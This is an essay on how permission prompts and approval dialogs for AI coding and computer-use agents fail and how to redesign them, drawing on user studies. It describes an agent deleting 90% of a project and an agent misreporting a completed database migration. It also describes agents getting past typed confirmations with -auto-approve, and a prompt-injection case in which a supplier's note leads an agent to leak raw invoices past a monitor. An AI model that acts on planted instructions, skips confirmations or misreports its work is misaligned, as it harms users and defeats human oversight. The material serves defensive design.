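User review was a factor in 105 of the 290 incident reports that Zhong and colleagues collected between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 80 involved automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't give enough information for a sound decision. Six reports fell into both groups.

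The reports show that automatic approval often removes the last chance to stop a mistake, but they don't establish that it caused the harm or that it is more dangerous. It appears in 28% of the reports, and a quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions now start without permission prompts. If that share were typical of all the agents and years in the collection, automatic approval would be only slightly more common among the reports than among sessions in general. The share probably wasn't typical, though, and sessions differ in length and risk.

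One Cursor user turned off deletion protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. The user had a good reason to turn the protection off, and the damage came mostly from leaving it off after that reason had passed.

Among the reports with enough information to judge recovery, 40% involved damage that people couldn't fully repair, and another 29% involved damage that took substantial effort to repair. People have more reason to report a lost project than an overwritten scratch file, so these rates don't apply to agent use as a whole. Of the 290 reports, 83 describe weaknesses in an agent without any demonstrated harm.

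### An experiment with requests nobody had made

Researchers can count wrong approvals only if they know which requests people should have refused. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, an experiment by Ting Yan, comes close to meeting this condition. In August 2026, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or permanently deleting an old work timesheet.

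Some participants had to allow or deny every action. Others answered only the ten actions that a model had flagged in advance, which included all seven excess actions. The rest first set standing rules, choosing "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

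| How the participants made decisions | People | Prompts per person | Excess actions approved at a prompt | Excess actions that ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answered every request | 34 | 18.0 | 96 of 238 (40.3%) | 40.3% |
| Answered requests flagged by a model | 44 | 10.0 | 142 of 308 (46.1%) | 46.1% |
| Wrote standing rules first | 35 | 10.9 | 133 of 199 (66.8%) | 60.4% |

People who answered every request approved 94.1% of the necessary actions and two in five of the actions that nobody had requested, so their overall approval rate was about 73%. This is far below the 97% in Claude Code, mainly because the experiment included so many unrequested actions.

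The group with standing rules chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules (81.4%). Nothing was pre-selected on the rules page, so the preference for "ask" wasn't a default effect. Participants may have wanted to decide case by case because they didn't know what the assistant would propose. In the private-information category, "never" would have blocked two excess actions and no necessary ones, but 23 of 35 people chose "ask" and ten chose "never".

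The "ask" setting is less cautious than it sounds because it postpones the decision. Of the 148 excess actions that ran in this group, 133 ran because somebody approved them at a prompt, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

The approval rates of 66.8% and 40.3% aren't directly comparable, because people with standing rules saw an excess action only if their rule for that category was "ask", whereas people in the other groups saw all seven. Those who chose "never" might have refused many of the requests they didn't see. If the group with standing rules had refused all 46 excess actions it never saw as prompts, its approval rate would have been 133 out of 245, or 54.3%, still above 40.3%. The difference in which requests people saw therefore doesn't explain the whole gap, and we can't tell from the experiment what explains the rest.

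Yan also found that, after adjustment, the group with standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer excess actions than the group that answered every request (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). It blocked 14.5 points fewer than the model-assisted group, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan added some participants to the standing-rules group later, without random assignment, but excluding them gave a similar result.

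Participants often approved actions at the prompt even though they had said before the task that an assistant should never take similar ones. In 56 cases, a participant had answered "never" beforehand, had a standing rule of "ask", and then saw the excess action. Participants approved it in 24 of those cases. Some people who say in a survey that they would never allow deletion may therefore approve it in the middle of a task.

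Some excess actions were harmless and welcome. Among people who answered every request, 88.2% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but their approval rate for the other six excess actions was 32.4%. In the same group, 35.3% approved permanently deleting the timesheet, the closest equivalent to deleting `old-data`, compared with 58.6% of those who saw it under a standing rule.

Reducing the number of prompts didn't visibly make people more careful. Participants who saw 10 requests approved slightly more of the excess actions than those who saw 18. They might have trusted the model's filtering, or the difference might be chance. Even 18 prompts are few for a long coding session, and participants spent about eight seconds on each, so the experiment provides little evidence about fatigue after hundreds of prompts.

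People reported feeling in control under all three arrangements, so a vendor that asked users whether they felt in control would have missed the difference in what the assistant did.

Yan compared different ways of making decisions. Neither that study, the survey by Salerno and colleagues, nor the incident analysis by Zhong and colleagues tested default buttons, so they don't show how many wrong approvals an agent's prompt would prevent by highlighting Deny instead of Approve. An experiment could measure this by randomly assigning the highlighted answer and including some requests that people should refuse.

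### When the one answering is also a model

AI agents increasingly encounter dialogs designed for people. An agent that operates a computer through its screen can click buttons, fill in forms and confirm actions in ordinary programs. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) tests whether defaults influence such agents too.

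Researchers sent 3,600 agents, running on six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, to a simulated grocery shop. Each had to choose its preferred product from a pair in six categories, such as bread, milk and coffee. In one condition, the shop pre-selected a product in each pair. The researchers varied which product was pre-selected, so that any general preference for one product would cancel out.

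| Model's reasoning setting | Chose the target product with nothing pre-selected | Chose it when the shop pre-selected it |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | about 50% | about 92% |
| High reasoning | about 50% | about 86% |

Setting reasoning to high, which lets models work through more of the problem in text before answering, reduced the default effect by only about six percentage points compared with switching reasoning off. Most of that reduction came from the larger models.

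The effect is much bigger than the 27-point average that Jachimowicz and colleagues found for people's yes-or-no choices, but the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. The agents had little reason to prefer one carton of milk over another, and keeping the pre-selected carton saved them a click and still completed the task.

It is only an inference that a pre-selected Approve would influence a model in the same way. An approval has a better and a worse answer, and a model instructed to protect files might reject a dangerous default even if it accepts defaults when shopping. The result is most relevant to an agent that encounters a dialog while doing something else. For example, if an agent is clearing disk space and another program opens a dialog with Delete selected, accepting the default would also seem to advance the agent's task.

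The inference is weaker for a reviewer like Claude Code's classifier, which judges a proposed action without operating a dialog. Changing which button is highlighted wouldn't affect such a reviewer unless its input included the highlight.

Text in the dialog might influence a model even more. In another condition, the shop labelled one product in each pair as having the highest customer satisfaction. The agents chose that product about 96% of the time without reasoning and 98% with high reasoning. If approvals work similarly, a line such as "Most users allow this" could sway a model that reads the dialog carefully, even without a default button.

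## Alternatives to a pre-selected answer for irreversible actions

A safe default protects people who press Enter by accident, but it does little for a developer who clicks Delete out of habit. That protection may be adequate for a file with a backup, but a single habitual click shouldn't be enough to trigger an action that nobody can reverse.

Designers can make it harder to approve without thinking, or they can make a wrong approval easier to repair.

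### Active choice

In an active choice, neither button responds to Enter or looks primary, and the dialog stays open until the person picks one. In the Bonn experiment by Altmann and colleagues, removing the default improved people's answers but took attention away from their other task. People can still click Delete out of habit, because clicking it is as quick as before.

A dialog can ask for a fact instead of permission. Before the folder `old-data` is deleted, it could ask whether another copy exists and offer the answers "Yes, I have checked", "No" and "I don't know". Only the first would allow the deletion. Brustoloni and Villamarín-Salomón (2007), in *Improving security decisions with polymorphic and audited dialogs*, built questions of this kind into an email program to stop people from opening infected attachments.

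People soon learn which answer gets them what they want, whether or not it is true. Brustoloni and Villamarín-Salomón therefore made the dialogs "polymorphic" by changing the order of the answers each time. The answer that finally opened the attachment also stayed inactive for a few seconds.

### Dialogs that keep changing

*Improving Computer-System Security with Polymorphic Warning Dialogs and Security-Conditioning Applications* (Villamarín Salomón, 2009) gives the fullest account of the tests. Thirteen people played office workers handling ten emails, each with a Word attachment. Their work required two of the attachments, and opening any of the other eight was an unjustified risk. People opened 79% of the risky attachments with the program's ordinary dialogs and 52% with the new ones. With the new dialogs, they still opened 25 of the 26 attachments they needed.

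The improvement may be smaller than it looks. Villamarín Salomón kept only people who had opened at least half of the risky attachments in the first round, which excluded five of the 18 recruits. People selected this way tend to open fewer risky attachments in a second round even if the dialog stays the same. The new dialogs also combined guidance, shuffled answers and a delay, so the test can't show which of these helped.

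The effect didn't fade during the session. It became clear only after the first three risky attachments, perhaps because people needed a few tries to notice the extra effort. But one session with eight risky attachments can't show whether the effect lasts for weeks.

In a three-week phone experiment by Vance and colleagues, 102 students saw about five permission warnings per weekday while installing apps. They had passed a quiz on which permissions to refuse, such as letting an app delete their photos. At the start, they rejected 87% of the apps that asked for one of these permissions. After three weeks, the figure was 55% for students whose warnings always looked the same and 76% for those whose warnings kept changing in appearance. The changing warning had 16 versions, and a busy coding agent could ask for approval often enough to show them all in a morning.

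Shuffling the buttons can also mislead careful users, because they rely on position too. The Entourage user who lost a folder had clicked where Cancel usually is. Changing a dialog's colours or animation avoids this problem.

### Waiting, swiping and retyping

Another approach is to direct attention to the one line that should decide the answer. *Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013) tested several ways of doing this on people who thought they were reviewing online games. One game appeared to need a browser plugin, and a dialog asked whether to install it. The dialog listed the publisher as "Microsoft Corporation" for some people and "Miicr0s0ft Corporation" for others. In total, 2,277 people reached the dialog, and each saw it once.

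Some versions only changed how the publisher's name looked. Others kept the install button inactive until the person had waited, swiped the mouse across the name or retyped it. These obstacles appeared only when somebody moved the mouse towards the install button, so refusing was always quick.

In a separate experiment, 872 people answered a stream of identical dialogs by clicking Yes. Partway through, a previously irrelevant line of text changed to an instruction to press No and finish early. The last column of the table gives the share who pressed No the first time the instruction appeared.

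| Design | Installed from the fake publisher | Installed from the real one | Noticed the change after many repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain dialog | 53 of 87 (61%) | 64 of 101 (63%) | 14% |
| Yellow text on black | 37 of 94 (39%) | 71 of 110 (65%) | 15% |
| Moving highlight and a five-second wait | 30 of 96 (31%) | 56 of 94 (60%) | 59% |
| Swiping across the text | 31 of 86 (36%) | 50 of 90 (56%) | 58% |
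| Retyping the text | 31 of 96 (32%) | 50 of 84 (60%) | 74% |

The yellow text worked well on people who saw it once but made almost no difference to people who had seen it many times. The designs that delayed people still worked after about 22 repeats, although some people may have tried No only because the obstacle annoyed them.

Everyone in that experiment had seen the dialog many times, so it couldn't show how much attention each design had lost. *Harder to Ignore?* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2014) added groups who had seen it only a few times. With the plain dialog, the share of people who responded to the change fell to a third with more repetition. Repetition also weakened some of the attention-drawing designs, but not the two that made people interact with the text itself.

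A longer wait didn't help people tell good requests from bad ones. In another of the 2013 experiments, a game asked for permission to store a cookie or to access every file on the computer. With a five-second wait, 27% allowed access to every file and 36% allowed the cookie. With ten seconds, the figures were 19% and 24%. Each group had fewer than 40 people, but the extra time seems to have made people less likely to approve either request, by about the same amount.

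An enforced delay also takes a lot of time when it applies to every prompt. Five seconds on each of 1,000 prompts adds up to 83 minutes. Swiping took a median of 37 seconds the first time and under five seconds with practice. Retyping was the slowest design, and in the experiment with the cookie it cut approval of the harmless request from 57% to 23%.

Attention doesn't guarantee good judgment, either. Of the 31 people who retyped "Miicr0s0ft" and installed the plugin anyway, 23 could later pick the fake name from a list. In pilot tests, people who did this often said their antivirus software made them feel safe.

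### Typing a name or the word "yes"

Typed confirmation is already common for serious deletions. GitHub, a website where developers store code, requires it for deleting a repository (a project's code and history). According to GitHub's *Deleting a repository*, the owner opens the settings, finds the "Danger Zone", confirms having read the warnings, types the repository's name to verify that it is the right one, and clicks a final button.

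Terraform, HashiCorp's program for creating and removing cloud servers and databases, requires users to type "yes" before it destroys everything it manages. The prompt in the example on Mintlify reads, "There is no undo. Only 'yes' will be accepted to confirm." Pressing Enter alone doesn't confirm the action, which is good protection against stray keypresses. But because the answer is the same every time, people can type it as automatically as they click a button.

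Users can also skip the question. HashiCorp's *terraform apply command* documents the `-auto-approve` option, which turns off interactive approval. In an online tutorial, Terraform Essentials' *4. destroy*, the instructor describes starting with three `destroy` commands in a row with this option, because the first attempt often fails on some cloud services. But the option removes the last check on all three commands. A coding agent that can run Terraform could also add the option, or type "yes" itself. Typed confirmation therefore protects against an agent's mistakes only if the agent can't supply the text.

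A name is the right thing to type when the main danger is deleting the wrong target. In the folder dialog, typing the name would not address the danger, since the developer knows the folder is called `old-data` but may not know that it holds the only copy of last year's measurements. Typing "no other copy" would draw their attention to that fact. The retyping experiments support this choice, because participants typed the information that should have decided their answer.

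### A second approver

With a second approver, the action runs only after two people agree to it. This takes more of people's time and may delay the work for hours. In the worked example with Approve pre-selected, one person let through 76% of harmful requests. Two such people would let through 58% if their mistakes were independent. Their mistakes probably wouldn't be independent, because both see the same description and the second may assume the first has checked. If the second always agrees with the first, the figure stays at 76%.

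The second approver therefore needs a separate reason to review the request, and preferably separate information. For example, a database administrator could check whether any program still uses a database, while the developer who asked for the deletion confirms that it is no longer needed. The agent must also not be able to approve the deletion through either person's account.

Having someone review answers afterwards takes less work. Villamarín Salomón tested this by warning people that auditors might see their answers and penalise them. Opening a risky attachment locked them out of their email for three minutes the first time and six minutes after that, and from the third time it also cost them a dollar. The seven participants opened 27% of the risky attachments, down from 66% with ordinary dialogs, and still opened every attachment they needed.

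Users disliked the system, rating their willingness to recommend it to a friend at 1.9 out of 5 on average. Some thought the penalties were unfair because the message had seemed to come from a colleague. A later review also comes too late to save a deleted folder, so it can only make people more careful next time.

### Undo and delayed execution

All of these methods depend on somebody making a good decision at the prompt. Undo lets people reverse a mistake they discover later. Blender's guidelines say that a dialog should never be the only protection against losing data, because people will click it away. The guidelines recommend measures such as saving automatically and moving overwritten files to the trash, although Blender hadn't yet built the trash feature when its developers wrote the page.

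Moving `old-data` to the trash would let the developer recover from a careless approval, but it wouldn't free any space while the folder stayed on the same disk. Keeping deleted data can also be wrong, for instance when a customer has asked a company to erase it.

People need to know what the undo covers. According to GitHub's *Restoring a deleted repository*, owners have 90 days to restore a repository, unless it belonged to a network of linked copies, called forks, that still exist. Deleting a repository also permanently removes team permissions, so an owner who restores the code may still have to work out who had access.

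Delayed execution suits actions that have no undo. For example, an email program can hold a message for ten minutes after the user approves it and let them cancel in the meantime. This only helps with mistakes that people notice during the delay. Since the default is still the risky action, sending the message, the delay should follow an approval rather than replace it.

### Showing what the action would do

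People who do read a prompt may still lack the information to answer it. The main example in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) is an agent that may send an outside auditor "summary totals only". Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called `report.csv`. It then asks to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name looks harmless, so the prompt gives no sign of a problem.

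The November 2026 study varied the information in the prompt but not the default. Eighty volunteers, 20 for each of four interfaces, each made 12 decisions, for a total of 960. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 16.3 seconds |
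| The exact action as well | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a log of earlier steps as well | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the combined effect | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 33.2 seconds |

From the first interface to the last, the approval rate fell by more than half for unsafe requests and by about six percentage points for legitimate ones. By contrast, *Improving Computer Security Dialogs*, an online study with 733 participants, found that redesigned warnings sometimes made people more motivated to take the safest action, but couldn't show that participants responded differently to high and low risks.

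Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts at all. The last interface added a sentence linking steps that the log listed separately, such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows". After adjustment, unsafe approvals were 7.9 points lower than with the log, but the 95% credible interval ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When violations depended on a chain of several steps, people approved seven of 30 with each interface.

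Such a sentence is also only as reliable as the software that writes it. Hossain and colleagues generate theirs from a record of what the agent did rather than from the agent's own account. They warn that a confident but wrong summary could mislead people, and they haven't yet tested whether reviewers would catch one.

### Asking less often

The fuller prompts took about twice as long to answer as the bare one, so the number people see matters. If the differences between the first and last interfaces held for the earlier set of 1,000 prompts, ten of them harmful, the fuller prompts would prevent about three wrong approvals, add about 58 wrong refusals and take nearly five more hours to answer. If each wrong refusal wastes a minute, this is worthwhile only if the average wrong approval is worse than losing 110 minutes.

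If most harmless requests run without a prompt, so that one in five of the remaining requests is harmful, the break-even point falls to about five minutes. These figures are rough because the volunteers faced far more unsafe requests than most users do and may have been more alert. But they show why a demanding dialog makes sense for a few risky actions and not for every file edit.

*The Fog of Warnings* found in an online experiment that people who had got used to an ordinary notification paid less attention to a one-time security warning, especially if the two looked alike. An agent that asks about everything in the same dialog box may therefore make people pay less attention to the one prompt that matters. But showing fewer prompts won't necessarily make people more careful, and it didn't in Yan's experiment.

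The objection to asking less often is that someone still has to make the decision. If an agent edits files without asking, someone decided in advance to allow it, possibly without knowing anything about the project. In Villamarín Salomón's design, the employer's policy determines which attachments people may open. The vendor usually sets the rule for a coding agent's starting mode.

This is a good reason to be careful about which prompts to remove, but keeping them all doesn't keep the user in control either. Users who tire of prompts often switch them all off, and then deletions run without approval, just as file edits do.

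The rule can at least start from the user's own instructions. Hossain and colleagues also tested their monitor as an automatic gate, which blocked actions that broke the user's restrictions or that it couldn't assess. With one of the two agents they tried, unauthorised actions went ahead in 52 of 120 attacks without the gate and in six with it. The agent completed 100 of 120 legitimate tasks with the gate, compared with 104 without it. When they removed the comparison with the user's instructions, leaving the monitor to rely on a general list of sensitive actions, it caught 30 of 80 violations that built up over several steps, down from 69, and raised three times as many false alarms.

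The gate also made errors, particularly when its records were incomplete. In that case, only 77% of legitimate tasks finished. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending uncertain cases to a person, with a note of what is missing. Users need a list of the actions that ran without a prompt and an easy way to change the rule that allowed them.

### Three requests from one agent

Suppose an agent works for a small company that takes hotel bookings online. In one afternoon, it proposes to edit a draft announcement, email a price list to an outside travel agency, and delete the old production database, which held live bookings until the company moved to a new system.

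| Request | Can people reverse it? | Before it runs | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the draft | Yes, from a saved version | No prompt | The edit goes ahead |
| Send the email | No, once somebody has read it | A full prompt with no default button, then a ten-minute hold | The email stays a draft |
| Delete the database | Only from a backup | Typed confirmation, a second approver and a month offline | The database stays |

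A prompt for the draft would take more time than it saves. Restoring the previous version takes a few seconds, while reading a full prompt takes about half a minute. This is true only if the agent can't erase the saved versions and the announcement isn't published automatically.

The email should have a prompt because the company can't take it back, and the price list might contain rates meant for someone else. The dialog should show the address, the text and where the attachment's contents came from. At 33 seconds each, ten such emails a day take five and a half minutes. Most mistakes would lead to an apology or some embarrassment, so a second approver would be excessive. Making people retype the address every time would annoy them, and they would soon start pasting it.

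Deleting the database could end the business, and the company will do it perhaps once in several years, so it is reasonable to spend an hour of two people's time on the approval. Suppose the agent reports that the move is complete, but a comparison shows that 312 bookings never reached the new system. The dialog should open with that number and have the first approver type "312 bookings missing" instead of the database's name, which they already know. The second approver should run the comparison separately.

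Even then, the agent should only take the database offline. If a forgotten program still depends on it, that program will fail while the data still exists, and staff can reconnect the database in minutes. The company pays for another month of storage and keeps a backup where the agent's account can't reach it. Permanent deletion at the end of the month needs a new approval, since the first covered only the reversible step.
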